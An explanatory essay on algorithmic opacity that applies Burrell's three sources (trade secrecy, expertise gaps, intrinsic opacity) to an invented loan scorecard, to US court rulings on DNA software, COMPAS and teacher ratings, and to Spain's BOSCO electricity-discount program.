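# Trade secrecy, expertise gaps and intrinsic opacity: what AI transparency, audit and explanation rules address

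## What are the three sources of opacity, and how can they be told apart?

Algorithmic opacity means that people cannot find out how a computer system turned its input into a decision. They may be the people the decision affects, such as a borrower refused a loan, or the judges, regulators and officials who have to check it. Banks, insurers, employers and public agencies now leave many decisions wholly or partly to software, and lawmakers in the European Union and the United States have responded with duties to disclose, explain, publish and submit to audit. How much any of these duties achieves depends on why the decision was opaque.

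The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three causes of opacity in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016). A firm or a state may withhold how its system works. The person looking at the system may lack the training to read it. And a system that has learned its own rules from data may work in a way that matches no human line of reasoning, so even its makers cannot translate it into reasons. Burrell thought the distinction important because a remedy for one cause may not help with another. The philosopher John Danaher, who summarised the argument on his blog (Philosophical Disquisitions, *What's happening inside the black box* (2016)), admitted that he had conflated all three in earlier work.

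### Rules, models and weights

In rule-based software, a programmer decides and writes down each rule, such as one that refuses any applicant who missed two payments in the past year. The rule may be a bad one, but anyone who can read the code can find it.

In machine learning, developers choose a general formula with adjustable numbers and supply past cases with known outcomes, such as loans that borrowers did or did not repay. A procedure then adjusts the numbers to bring the formula's outputs as close as possible to the known outcomes. The resulting numbers are called weights, and a model can have anywhere from a handful of them to the billions in a large language model. The trained model consists of the formula and its weights, with no written rules for what counts against an applicant.

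One organisation (the provider) often develops a system that another (the deployer) uses to make decisions. A bank that buys a credit score may know little about the score itself.

The legal rules differ mainly in who gets the information. A publication rule requires a provider or deployer to release information to the public. An audit rule lets a qualified outsider examine the system, often in confidence. An explanation rule requires the deployer to tell an affected person how or why it reached a particular decision. In a lawsuit, a judge can also order a party to hand documents to its opponent.

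### What each cause looks like, and Burrell's remedies

Secrecy is the most familiar cause, and its main legal form is the trade secret, which US and EU law define in nearly the same way. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021) for its trade secrets chapter, the owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must have independent economic value because others who could profit from it neither know it nor can readily find it out by proper means. Formulas, methods, programs and codes can all qualify. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) requires that the information not be generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information, that it have commercial value because it is secret, and that whoever lawfully controls it have taken reasonable steps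 to keep it secret. A lender's scoring formula would ordinarily meet both definitions, regardless of how it affects the people being scored.

Trade secret protection is narrower than everyday use of the term suggests. Both laws generally treat reverse engineering as lawful. The recitals of the European Union directive (the explanatory paragraphs at its front) add that the directive does not affect rules that require firms to disclose trade secrets to the public or to authorities, and that acquiring a secret in a statutory audit is lawful. A trade secret therefore gives its holder a right against people who take, use or leak the information improperly. The holder cannot refuse a disclosure required by statute just because the information is a trade secret, unless the statute makes an exception.

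Burrell's remedy for secrecy is to open the system to scrutiny, if necessary by auditors who keep what they see confidential. Danaher thought secrecy should be the easiest kind of opacity to fix, because people create it on purpose and can stop, but he took seriously the interests that would resist.

Burrell called the next cause technical illiteracy. "Expertise gap" is a fairer name, because the person who lacks the expertise may be a capable judge or doctor. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), which is mostly about soldiers, takes from Burrell the point that opacity can depend on the user as well as the system, so a system that is understandable in principle can still be opaque to the person who has to work with it. The remedies Burrell suggested are slow: wider teaching of programming, and journalists with enough training to explain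 the technology to the public. Ignacio Cofone warns in *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* (2026) that an official who cannot evaluate a vendor's technical claims may end up deferring to them, which leaves nobody overseeing the decision.

The third source, usually called intrinsic opacity, is the mismatch between the way a machine optimises and what Burrell called "the demands of human-scale reasoning". Burrell demonstrated it on two models small enough to examine part by part. *Data over dialogue* (2025) uses Burrell's phrase in discussing medical AI.

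One of Burrell's examples was a neural network that reads handwritten digits. Its input is the brightness of each pixel. Each unit in a middle, "hidden" layer multiplies every brightness by a weight, adds up the products and passes on a result. A final layer combines those results into a score for each of the ten digits. A person explaining the task would break it into parts, such as checking for a closed loop, a horizontal bar or a slanting stroke. Burrell looked at what the hidden units respond to and found that they don't correspond to subtasks like these, even though the network identifies the digits correctly.

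Burrell's other model was a spam filter with a vocabulary of 1,899 words and a weight for each. It added up the weights of the words in an email and classed the email as spam if the total was high enough. A human reader recognises the "Nigerian" scam as a genre in which a stranger writes about a fortune and asks for help. The filter gave the word "Nigeria" a weight close to zero. When she removed the references to money and the word "please" from such an email, the filter reclassified it as legitimate.

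Two teaching-scale models illustrate slightly different forms of the mismatch, though they are not evidence of how common it is. In the digit network, it is hard to say what the parts are doing. In the spam filter, anyone who can add can see exactly why an email scored as it did, but a person would not accept the answer ("because of *please*") as a reason. Some of what is called intrinsic opacity is of this second kind, where the computation is perfectly legible but makes little human sense.

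Burrell offered only partial remedies for the mismatch: reduce the number of features a model uses, test it from outside, or keep machine learning out of some critical decisions. Danaher was more pessimistic and saw no solution except to redesign systems so that they do not depend on such mechanisms. Cofone, writing ten years later, agrees that the engineers behind a large model often cannot say why a given input produced a given output. But they can still describe what data went in, how the developers tested the system and how often it is wrong. The two positions are compatible because they concern different questions. A regulator can use error rates to judge whether a model works well, but a borrower cannot learn from them why the bank refused a loan.

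Other papers classify opacity differently. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025) distinguishes "accidental" opacity, which includes secrecy and poor documentation, from opacity "per se". *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) has three kinds: "shallow" opacity comes from power structures, "standard" opacity comes from the method of processing, and "deep" opacity concerns informational content. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adapts Burrell's scheme to AI governance and expands it to six forms, including an "adversarial" one in which the governed system behaves strategically. For judging legal remedies, Burrell's scheme has one clear advantage over the two-way split, which is that it separates secrecy from the expertise gap instead of grouping all avoidable obstacles together. Publishing a formula ends secrecy but may leave the expertise gap unchanged.

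### A test, worked on one refused loan

The three sources usually occur together, so telling them apart means working out how much each contributes to the opacity of a particular decision. One way to do this is to imagine removing them in order.

Suppose the lender gives the applicant everything it has: code, weights, training data, documentation and her own file. Whatever she can now understand was opaque only because of secrecy. Next, suppose she passes it all to an expert with time and suitable tools. The expertise gap is whatever the expert can understand but she could not. Anything the expert still cannot understand is intrinsically opaque. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) describes this last kind of opacity, in which a system's creators can have the source code, the trained parameters and the datasets and still find it difficult or impossible to see how these combine to form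 a decision.

"Understand" needs pinning down, or the test will give whatever answer one likes. For a refused loan, a person understands the refusal if she can say which facts in the file led to it, roughly how much each one mattered, and what different facts would have led to approval. (Whether the refusal was justified is a further question, which even a complete understanding leaves open.)

Take a lender that uses a scorecard, a table that gives points for facts about the applicant. The figures below are invented.

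| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| Missed payments in the past two years | none: 40; one: 20; two or more: 0 |
| Share of credit limit in use | under 30%: 30; 30–70%: 18; over 70%: 5 |
| Age of oldest account | over five years: 20; otherwise: 8 |
| Time in current job | over two years: 10; otherwise: 4 |

The lender approves anyone with 65 points or more. The applicant has missed one payment, uses 80 percent of her credit limit, has a seven-year-old account and has held her job for three years. She scores 20 + 5 + 20 + 10 = 55, so the lender refuses her.

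If the scorecard is secret, the applicant knows only that she failed. Once the lender hands over the table, she can see without an expert's help that she fell ten points short and that paying her balances down to 60 percent of the limit would have brought her to 68. Secrecy accounted for nearly all of the opacity, but the table doesn't explain why one missed payment deducts twenty points rather than ten. The answer is in the training data, and she would need a statistician to check it.

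Now let the lender publish the scorecard in advance. There is no secrecy left, and what remains depends on the format. As a table of points it is readable by most people who take the trouble. But statisticians commonly fit scorecards by logistic regression, and the lender could equally well publish the model in that form:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Here p is the estimated probability that the borrower will repay, each x stands for a fact about the borrower, and each b is a weight. The points in the table are those weights on a more convenient scale. The formula and the table contain the same information, but most applicants could not use the formula, while a statistician could convert it back into points in an afternoon. The opacity here is almost entirely an expertise gap, and the lender could close most of it by changing the layout.

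In the last case the lender publishes a model that consists of 500 decision trees. A decision tree is a chart of yes-or-no questions (more than one missed payment? more than 40 percent of the limit in use?) that ends in a number. An applicant's score is the sum of the 500 numbers. If reaching each number takes up to six questions, the score depends on up to 3,000 comparisons. Here too, nothing is secret. The applicant cannot work through the file, but an expert can follow any single tree and recompute the score exactly. The expert can also change one fact, run the model again and find, perhaps, that a lower card balance would have meant approval. The expertise gap therefore explains much of why the model is opaque to the applicant.

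The expert cannot give a short general account of how the model treats card balances. The balance appears in hundreds of trees, at different cut-offs and after different earlier questions, so the same balance may count heavily against one applicant and barely affect another. The expert can report what the model does for any given person, but a rule that is accurate for everyone may be almost as long as the model. Separate methods can estimate how much each fact contributed, and some researchers would replace such models with simple ones, but neither makes the 500 trees easier to understand.

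The result also depends on the tools available to the expert. If better tools are developed, some of what counted as intrinsic opacity becomes an expertise gap, even though the model has not changed.

### Where the categories blur

Software can be opaque to its own programmers even without machine learning. Eurozine describes a conversation between the computer scientists Klaus Haefner and Joseph Weizenbaum that *Der Spiegel* published in 1987. The moderator, Michael Haller, remarked that programmers often cannot understand the complex operations they wrote, so they treat the program as a black box and watch what comes out. Danaher likewise noted that large teams build code from older code and connect it to other systems, and that the decisions that affect people often come from the combined systems.

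The test above does not clearly classify such a codebase. A large enough team could probably work through it given enough years, since a person wrote each line for some purpose, which suggests a very large expertise gap. The distinction makes little practical difference to a court with a hearing next month. It matters more to a legislature, which can require programmers to document the purpose of their code. No equivalent record exists for the individual weights of a trained model, because nobody chose them one by one.

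Secrecy can also stop outsiders from running the test. Until the lender discloses its model, the applicant cannot know whether it is a four-line table or 500 trees, so she cannot check a claim that it is too complex to explain. Cofone's example is nH Predict, which a UnitedHealth subsidiary used to predict how long elderly patients on Medicare Advantage plans would need care after leaving hospital. These plans are the privately run form of US public health insurance for older people. The company resisted disclosure for years, until a federal court in Minnesota ordered it in March 2026 to produce policies, training materials, performance records and information about the workings of its internal AI review board.

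According to the lawsuit, patients won about nine in ten of their appeals against the tool's denials, but fewer than one patient in 500 appealed. People who appeal are likely to have stronger cases than those who do not, so this success rate is not an error rate for all denials. It still justified further investigation, and finding it required neither the source code nor an understanding of the model. Any complexity in the model had no bearing on whether the company could have released the figure.

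Secrecy meant to prevent gaming also fits the test poorly because the test assumes that a model stays the same when people learn how it works. If applicants respond to disclosure by changing their data, the published scorecard may no longer predict what it did before.

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, define gaming as socially undesirable strategic behaviour that wins people favourable outcomes they do not merit. According to Cofone, gaming is a real concern only if people can change the criterion, the change is easy, and it does not actually improve their standing. In the scorecard example, an applicant who learns that missed payments lower her score can only respond by paying on time, which makes her a better risk. One who learns the 70 percent cut-off might game it by moving a balance, for the week of the application, to an account the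 lender cannot see. The objection therefore applies only to one line of the table, or to the exact cut-off in that line, and the rest can be disclosed. Cofone and Strandburg's *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019) had already called blanket claims that disclosure leads to gaming "over-blown".

### How much secrecy is warranted

The law professor Frank Pasquale (2015), in *The Black Box Society*, took the most suspicious view of such claims. Pasquale defined opacity as "remediable incomprehensibility", which excludes anything nobody could ever understand; a note classes that as mystery. People create the opacity that remains, and it takes three forms: "real" secrecy, such as locks and passwords; legal secrecy, which forbids insiders to talk; and obfuscation, such as answering a request for information with 30 million pages. Pasquale suspected that businesses encourage the belief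 that markets are unknowable in order to avoid regulation, and noted that trade secrecy makes it practically impossible to test whether a firm's judgments of people are valid, honest or fair.

Burrell's scheme handles obfuscation least well. The firm that handed over the 30 million pages disclosed everything, but it replaced the secret with an expertise gap, or at least a shortage of reading time. Pasquale saw the same thing in finance, where firms responded to transparency rules by making transactions more complicated, and he concluded that regulators should sometimes limit the complexity itself. A lender could respond to a disclosure law in the same way, by replacing its scorecard with the 500 trees on the day the law took effect.

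The book's account of technology companies is somewhat dated. Pasquale argued that the methods of companies like Google and Facebook were hard to understand mainly because of secrecy and scale, and less because of complexity. That was a reasonable claim about search rankings in 2015, but it is harder to make about large language models, whose own developers cannot fully explain their outputs. Because the book's definition of opacity covers only what can be remedied, it also doesn't help in deciding whether a particular model's opacity can be.

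Pasquale accepted that some secrecy is warranted, because nobody wants terrorists to know exactly what security agents look for. The commercial argument is that secrecy encourages investment. According to the European Union directive's recitals, firms invest in know-how because they expect a return from being first, small and medium-sized firms rely on trade secrets more than large ones, and investment falls when rivals can take the results. Cofone grants that this concern is often legitimate in competitive markets for consumer products. It is weaker where a public agency has paid for the system, or where the system makes regulated decisions about credit, employment or insurance, because the product's social value in those cases lies in its accuracy and fairness, and secrecy about validation and errors keeps people from checking either.

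Cofone and Strandburg treat a decision-maker as, to some degree, an agent of the public. They would not accept at face value an agent's claim that disclosure would reveal trade secrets or let people game the system, because an agent with something to hide has the same reasons to make that claim as an honest one. They also doubt one of the claim's premises. The manuscript version of *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) cites two studies in which transparency could make predictions more accurate even though people responded strategically.

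Much of the remaining conflict comes from treating disclosure as a single act. The manuscript distinguishes the people the system makes decisions about, the public, and commercial competitors. These groups want different information and use it differently. The refused applicant needs her 55 points and the line of the table that led to her refusal. The public can judge the lender by its error rates. A regulator may need the weights and can read them in confidence. The lender's rivals would like the whole table, and only their gain would cause the kind of loss that trade secret law exists to prevent.

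## How have US courts treated trade secret claims over decision software?

When a US government body uses software against someone, that person can ask a judge to order disclosure of how the software works. The owner may respond by claiming a trade secret privilege, which is a right to withhold evidence because it is a trade secret. Under almost identical wording in California and New Jersey, the privilege fails if it would tend to conceal fraud or "otherwise work injustice". If the decision takes away liberty or property, the person can also rely on the constitutional guarantee of due process, which includes a fair chance to answer the case against them. Between 2015 and 2021, courts in four states applied these rules to DNA software, a criminal risk score and a rating of schoolteachers, and each court chose a different remedy.

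### Chubbs and the need for the code

TrueAllele, a program made by the Pittsburgh company Cybergenetics, interprets DNA samples that are too small or too mixed for ordinary analysis. It calculates a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the DNA data are if the suspect contributed to the sample than if an unrelated person did. Los Angeles prosecutors used it against Martell Chubbs, whom they had charged with murdering a 17-year-old in 1977. Another laboratory had estimated that about one African American in 10,000 would match the DNA profile. Cybergenetics reported that the match to Chubbs was 1.62 quintillion times more probable than a coincidence.

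Chubbs's lawyer asked for the source code, the program's instructions as the programmers wrote them. Cybergenetics had never shown it to anyone outside the company, including the prosecutors. The defence received manuals, articles, patent documents and a report on the program's assumptions, and the company offered to run extra tests. The trial judge ordered disclosure and was willing to issue a protective order, which lets named people inspect confidential material but forbids them to share it. The prosecution still refused, so the judge excluded the TrueAllele results.

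In *The People v. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County* (2015), the California Court of Appeal overturned the disclosure order. It applied a test from civil litigation that requires anyone seeking a trade secret to first make a "particularized showing" that it is relevant and necessary to their case. Chubbs's DNA expert had sworn that he could not properly check the analysis without the code, but had not explained how he would use it. The judges also agreed with an earlier Pennsylvania ruling that scientists can validate a program without its code. They concluded that the right to confront witnesses did not extend to privileged material before trial.

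The defence complained about secrecy, but the expertise gap decided the appeal. Chubbs needed someone who could explain, without seeing any of the 170,000 lines of code, what a reader might find in them and why it would matter. That is a question for a software engineer, and his expert's field was DNA. The opinion is unpublished, so California's rules generally prevent other parties from citing it. According to slides from Cybergenetics (2022), Chubbs pleaded no contest in 2016.

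### What Loomis could and could not see

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included scores from COMPAS, a program that the company Northpointe designed to help corrections departments predict reoffending. The judge refused probation, citing the scores along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record.

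Loomis could see three bars rating his risk of pretrial, general and violent reoffending on a scale of one to ten, and all three were high. He could also see 21 questions and answers about his criminal history (for instance, that he had 12 earlier arrests) and could correct any wrong answers. According to Northpointe's published guide, the scores depended largely on criminal history, with limited use of factors such as substance abuse. Neither Loomis nor the judge, who had the same copy, could see how much weight each factor carried or how the program calculated a score from them. In the invented example of the refused borrower, this would be like seeing the facts in the file and the total score, but not the points given for each fact.

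In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin held that this was enough for due process, because Loomis could check his answers and argue that other facts outweighed the score. It ordered no disclosure. Instead it barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and from treating them as the determinative factor in whether an offender could safely stay in the community. Judges must also give independent reasons for the sentence. And every pre-sentence report with a COMPAS score must now carry five cautions:

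- The vendor has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how COMPAS weighs factors and determines scores.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately classifies minority offenders as higher risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet cross-validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment.
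- Northpointe developed COMPAS for decisions by the corrections department about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

These warnings give a judge reasons to distrust the score but no way to correct it. A judge told that scores may be too high for minority defendants still can't tell whether an eight should be a seven or a four. The requirement of independent reasons is probably the better safeguard, since it limits the damage a wrong score can do. But it is an odd defence of the score, because if the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, as the sentencing judge said, the score contributed nothing. If a score does change a sentence, its accuracy matters, and the defendant can't test the calculation.

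Because COMPAS's method was secret, the court also could not settle a dispute between the two sides over whether the program treated being male as a risk factor or merely compared men with other men. It nevertheless concluded that the program's use of gender promoted accuracy. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been "a significant problem". Lawyers for both sides had few answers when the judges asked how the program worked, and the court had turned down Northpointe's offer to file a brief, over Abrahamson's dissent.

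### Houston's teachers

From 2011 to 2015 the Houston school district rated many of its teachers partly with EVAAS, a program from the software company SAS that compares the growth in test scores of a teacher's students with the statewide average. The district aimed to retain no more than 15 percent of the teachers rated ineffective. SAS withheld its code from both the teachers and the district. The district neither checked the scores nor hired anyone else to do so, so it knew little more than the teachers did about whether the scores were correct.

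In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas allowed the teachers' procedural due process claim to go forward. The judge relied on an earlier case in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests and could not have their urine samples retested because the samples no longer existed. A teacher with a low score was in a similar position, but each score also depended on data about other teachers' students, so nobody could verify one score without the data behind all of them. The district had told teachers that it would not recalculate an individual score even after finding a mistake, because it would have to pay to rerun the whole analysis, which might change everyone else's results.

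The judge did not order SAS to disclose anything. He wrote that if a public agency makes high-stakes employment decisions with secret algorithms that are incompatible with due process, the remedy is to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". The case then settled. The American Federation of Teachers said the settlement effectively ended the use of such scores to dismiss Houston teachers, because the district had no contractor "willing or able" to meet the court's standard.

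Houston's teachers thus got more protection against a secret score than a defendant facing prison got in Wisconsin. The difference is partly explained by the facts, since Loomis could check his answers while a teacher had no access to most of the data, and the Houston judge noted that COMPAS had not been determinative in Loomis's sentence. The teachers' protection was also narrow. The judge dismissed their claim that EVAAS was too unreliable to be a rational measure of teaching, because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". On this reading, a district may use a poor measure as long as a teacher can check that the vendor calculated it correctly.

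Missing information is enough to explain why the union's expert could not reproduce the scores, so his failure doesn't show that the software was intrinsically opaque. He had far more access to the code than any teacher, but he testified that an outsider would need the equations, source code, decision rules and assumptions, which SAS treated as proprietary.

### New Jersey orders disclosure

TrueAllele came before an appeal court again after a fatal shooting in Jersey City in 2017. The program had linked Corey Pickett to a revolver and a ski mask that police found along his escape route. Before a New Jersey jury can hear evidence from a novel scientific method, a judge must hold a Frye hearing to decide whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts the method. Pickett's lawyers asked for the program's code at that hearing, and the trial judge refused.

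In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, reversed that decision. It held that a defendant who shows a particularised need may obtain the source code and development records, such as tests, bug reports and change logs, under a protective order. In assessing that need, a trial judge considers whether there is a rational basis for disclosure (including what the defence expert says), how specific the request is, how the court can protect the company's property, and any other factors particular to the case.

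This is close to the California test, and the program was the same, but the evidence of need was different. Pickett's expert, Nathaniel Adams, was a systems engineer who had already reviewed the code of two rival DNA programs, and his 24-page declaration explained which materials he wanted and what he would do with them. The law was also more favourable, because in 2008 New Jersey's highest court had made a breathalyser manufacturer open its code to independent review. By 2021, errors had also been found in both of the rival DNA programs.

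The judges treated computer science as a separate field whose acceptance mattered, because software can carry out a sound statistical method incorrectly. No court had examined whether TrueAllele's code did what Cybergenetics said it did. The judges counted eighteen courts that had refused independent evaluation of the code, but the number did not persuade them. Many of those courts had followed the 2012 Pennsylvania ruling, which rested on two studies co-written by Mark Perlin, a co-founder of the company, and the judges called the result a "house of cards".

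### Wexler's case against the privilege, and the replies

The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler argued in the *Stanford Law Review* that criminal courts should not recognise a trade secret privilege at all. Written Description (2017), an intellectual property blog, reported that she expected such claims to become more common because data-driven software had become harder to patent and a 2016 federal statute seemed to have made trade secrets more valuable. Samuelson (2017), reviewing the article in *Questioning Trade Secret Privileges in Criminal Cases*, agreed that judges are wrong to think the privilege is sound and long established. Judges created the privilege in most states, so they can also correct it.

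Wexler's main point is that the privilege protects owners more than trade secret law does. That law would give an owner no remedy when an expert reads code under a court order, because the expert is not misusing the secret. A protective order already guards against leaks, so also letting the owner withhold the code does little except disadvantage the defendant. Companies in patent suits regularly have to show source code to the other side's experts under such orders. A defendant facing prison has more at stake than a patent holder and is much less likely to be a business rival of the code's owner.

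Levine and Flowers describe how prosecutors themselves use protective orders when the secret belongs to the victim of a theft. Their paper, *Your Secrets Are Safe With Us*, also lists appealing mid-case and choosing alternative charges among the Justice Department's tools, which suggests that prosecutors do not always think a protective order is enough.

Vendors reply first that they need secrecy to recover what they spend on innovation. Perlin told the California courts that Cybergenetics had spent millions of dollars over twenty years on TrueAllele, that a basic licence cost $60,000, and that a competitor with the code could easily copy the program. The Pennsylvania court agreed that nobody could market TrueAllele if it were available for free, but letting a defence expert inspect the code doesn't make it available for free. According to Written Description, the law professor Natalie Ram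 goes further and argues that these technologies do not need trade secrecy to reach an efficient level of innovation. The Houston settlement supports the vendors' argument a little more, because if the union was right, contractors chose to lose that use of their product rather than meet the court's standard. How much that loss matters depends on whether the product was worth using.

The worry about leaks is harder to dismiss. Punishing someone for leaking code does not make it secret again, and each new case lets more people see it. The trial judge in Chubbs's case accepted that some of the code would come out at trial even with a protective order, although California allows judges to close part of a hearing to prevent this. But civil courts take the same risk when the parties are actual competitors. The vendor in a criminal case is not on trial, but it chose to supply the evidence.

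The most substantial reply is that validation studies make reading the code unnecessary. In a validation study, scientists run the program on samples, ideally from known contributors, and check whether its answers are right. This can reveal faults that no one reading the code would notice, and guidelines for forensic laboratories call for this kind of testing, not code review. The Appellate Division conceded that testing had first revealed errors in the rival program STRmix. Thirteen days after the ruling, STRmix (2021) complained that several briefs in the case had misdescribed its software.

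The studies of TrueAllele had weaknesses, however. Of the 36 studies, seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and Perlin had written six of those and advised on the other. One of the groups supporting Pickett pointed out that all the studies cited were older than the version of the program used in his case. Any such study is also limited because scientists have no true likelihood ratio to compare with the program's result, whereas they can check a breathalyser against a blood test. They can test whether the program tends to include real contributors and exclude other people, but not whether a likelihood ratio of 1.62 quintillion should have been 1.62 trillion.

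In its own defence, Cybergenetics published results from nine methods applied to the Chubbs data. All nine favoured a match to Chubbs, which is some evidence that the match was not produced by faulty code. But the ratios ranged from about ten thousand to more than a quintillion, and TrueAllele's was the highest. Some spread is expected because simpler methods use less of the data, but the methods' agreement on a match does not show that the largest ratio is right.

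Outsiders also need access to validation studies if vendors are to offer them as a substitute for code. In 2018, according to Justia's *California v. Superior Court (Dominguez)* (2018), another California appeal court told a trial judge to deny a defendant the STRmix program, its code and the developer's internal validation studies.

### How a protective order works, and who can use it

The California Court of Appeal has described the state's statutory procedure for protecting trade secrets in court. The owner files a motion for a protective order, with a sworn statement that identifies the secret without revealing it. The order can restrict the material to the lawyers and their staff and let the defendant view it only with counsel or at counsel's offices. An expert needs the judge's approval to see the material and may have to sign the order. The judge may ask for the expert's employment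 history and must reject an expert who competes with the owner unless no other is available. Documents that reveal the secret stay out of the public file unless the judge approves.

The terms of access determine whether it is useful. In Pickett's case the prosecution was willing in principle to allow an inspection, but the two sides spent months arguing over the terms. Cybergenetics made an offer and later softened it, and the defence proposed its own order.

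| | Cybergenetics' first offer | The defence's proposed order |
|---|---|---|
| Experts excluded | anyone with a commercial, research or employment interest in a rival product | anyone with a commercial or employment interest in a rival product |
| Inspection | at a time and place the company chose, under supervision and on video | on a stand-alone computer that the company supplied |
| Notes | handwritten only, and surrendered to the company | notes, necessary software, and screenshots of relevant lines |
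| Breach | automatic $1,000,000 penalty | civil and criminal sanctions for wilful breach |

Both versions would have kept the code from competitors, but the company's would also have made it very hard to check. Perlin himself estimated that a person reading ten lines an hour would need about eight and a half years to read the code, and Adams wanted to run and test it, not just read it. The Appellate Division left the final terms to the trial judge but noted that a federal court in California with many large patent cases has a model order. That order lets experts print parts of the code and sets no automatic financial penalty.

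Even on good terms, a protective order removes only secrecy. Pickett could have read all 170,000 lines in his lawyer's office and learned nothing about whether the program had treated him correctly. One expert may not be enough either. In *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law on Motion to Compel TrueAllele*, Spearman, a Washington trial judge, wrote that when code is reviewed in patent cases, a subject expert identifies the relevant part of the program and a software engineer then studies it. Adams likewise expected to consult specialists in biology and statistics. A defendant also needs such people before the inspection, because the particularised showing depends on what they say. Pickett had the state public defender's office, an experienced engineer and briefs from six sets of outside supporters, which few defendants can count on.

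Confidentiality makes the expertise gap more expensive to close. The order that Pickett's own lawyers proposed allowed the expert to use the code only to prepare Pickett's defence. The next defendant would have to obtain a new order and pay for another review of the same program.

### The law after Pickett

These rulings leave the law divided by state. New Jersey's published decision covers novel DNA software at the admissibility hearing and does not give defendants a general right to inspect every program the state uses. Courts elsewhere can follow the eighteen refusals instead. Wisconsin's court called for caution with risk scores and independent reasons for the sentence. The Houston ruling came from one federal trial judge, and the case settled. The most recent of the four decisions is from 2021, so later rulings or statutes may have changed the law in some states.

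In 2019, Representative Mark Takano of California introduced the Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act, which proposed to set testing standards for forensic software and to stop the use of trade secret privileges to withhold evidence from criminal defendants. Civil courts have continued to order disclosure of records about how organisations use software, as in the nH Predict case in March 2026. Lawyers can read most of these records without a software engineer.

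## What stays hard to understand after the code is disclosed?

Martell Chubbs and Corey Pickett each had to persuade a judge that an expert would find something useful in code that neither side's lawyers had seen. For a few decision systems, nobody has to guess what is there, because outsiders obtained the documents, the code or the trained model and published their findings. The outsiders met a different obstacle in each of three systems: a Spanish program that applies fixed rules to claims for an electricity discount, a New York program that calculates DNA statistics, and a Dutch model trained on past investigations to flag people for suspected welfare fraud.

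### BOSCO and the missing rule

Spain gives poorer and otherwise vulnerable households a discount on their electricity bills, called the *bono social*. After a court ruling in 2016, the government tightened the conditions and made everyone reapply by the end of 2018. Electricity companies handle the applications and check who qualifies using BOSCO, a program run by the ministry for ecological transition. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Spain*, about 1.5 million applicants had succeeded by the deadline, out of an estimated 4.5 million people who met the criteria, and more than half a million had been refused. The gap doesn't measure the software's errors, because many eligible people never applied and some refusals were surely correct.

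Civio, a non-profit newsroom in Madrid, had built a website with Spain's competition regulator to guide people through the application. Refused applicants began to contact it with similar stories. A widowed pensioner, for instance, could qualify because of her status even if her income was above the limit for the means-tested discount, but BOSCO automatically rejected her if she applied under the means test.

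El Derecho's *El caso BOSCO ante la Sala Tercera del Tribunal Supremo* reports that in 2018 Civio asked the ministry for BOSCO's technical specification, the results of tests checking the program against that specification, the source code, and anything else that would explain how the program worked. The ministry did not reply, and in February 2019 Spain's transparency council ordered it to release everything except the source code. According to Civio's *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025), the functional description and the test cases were enough to show that BOSCO's design itself excluded people who were entitled to the discount.

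The most important finding about BOSCO was made without seeing any of its code, because BOSCO applies rules that people wrote down twice, first in a regulation and then in a specification for the programmers. Anyone with patience and some knowledge of benefits law can compare the two documents, without using statistics. If the regulation offers a route to the discount and the specification leaves it out, the program will refuse everyone who depends on that route, even if the programmers follow the specification correctly.

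It can't show whether the programmers followed the specification. The test results help a little, but only for situations somebody thought to test. Civio wanted the code to rule out further errors. At the final hearing, it offered to settle for the part of the code that makes the decision, so that it could check that part against the legal criteria.

### Seven years for the source code

The transparency council had refused access to the code on grounds of intellectual property. Two courts upheld the refusal, in 2021 and 2024, and added security as a ground. *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), the Spanish Supreme Court judgment that ended the case, sets out their reasons. A government IT official had warned that an attacker who studied the code might find a flaw the ministry didn't know about. The attacker could then read or alter records of applicants' income, disabilities or experience of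 gender violence, mine cryptocurrency on the ministry's computers, or run scams in its name.

The second court, the Audiencia Nacional, also reasoned that BOSCO was only a tool, and that whether a refusal was lawful depended on the law, whatever the software did. Someone wrongly refused could challenge the refusal. That is true in principle, but BOSCO gave no reasons, so the applicant would not know what to challenge. El Derecho adds a procedural difficulty. The last step is private, because the electricity company applies or withholds the discount, so any complaint would fall under consumer law and would not go to the administrative courts.

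On 11 September 2025 the Supreme Court ordered the government to release the code. The court accepted that intellectual property and security can limit access to public information, but required the government to show a specific harm and weigh it against the public interest. In Civio's account of the ruling, the public interest was strong because BOSCO made decisions automatically, without giving reasons, and because one error in a program has a "multiplier effect" across thousands of applications. Spain also had no independent authority to check that such programs worked.

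On intellectual property, the government had alleged only a "mere risk of potential harm", and its claim was weaker still because the state owned the program and had no market to lose. On security, the judges replied that designers can foresee most of the risks and build against them, and that nobody could ever obtain code if every release counted as a security breach. They thought outside scrutiny might even expose flaws and get them fixed, but conceded that this benefit was as hypothetical as the danger. *The social value of the freedom to study source code*, an analysis by the free-software organisation FSFE, notes the court's further point that the code contains no applicant's personal data.

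The security reasoning would apply to most government software. The intellectual property reasoning applies less well, because no company stood to lose a trade secret in this case. A Spanish agency that had bought its program from a vendor would have a stronger argument against disclosure.

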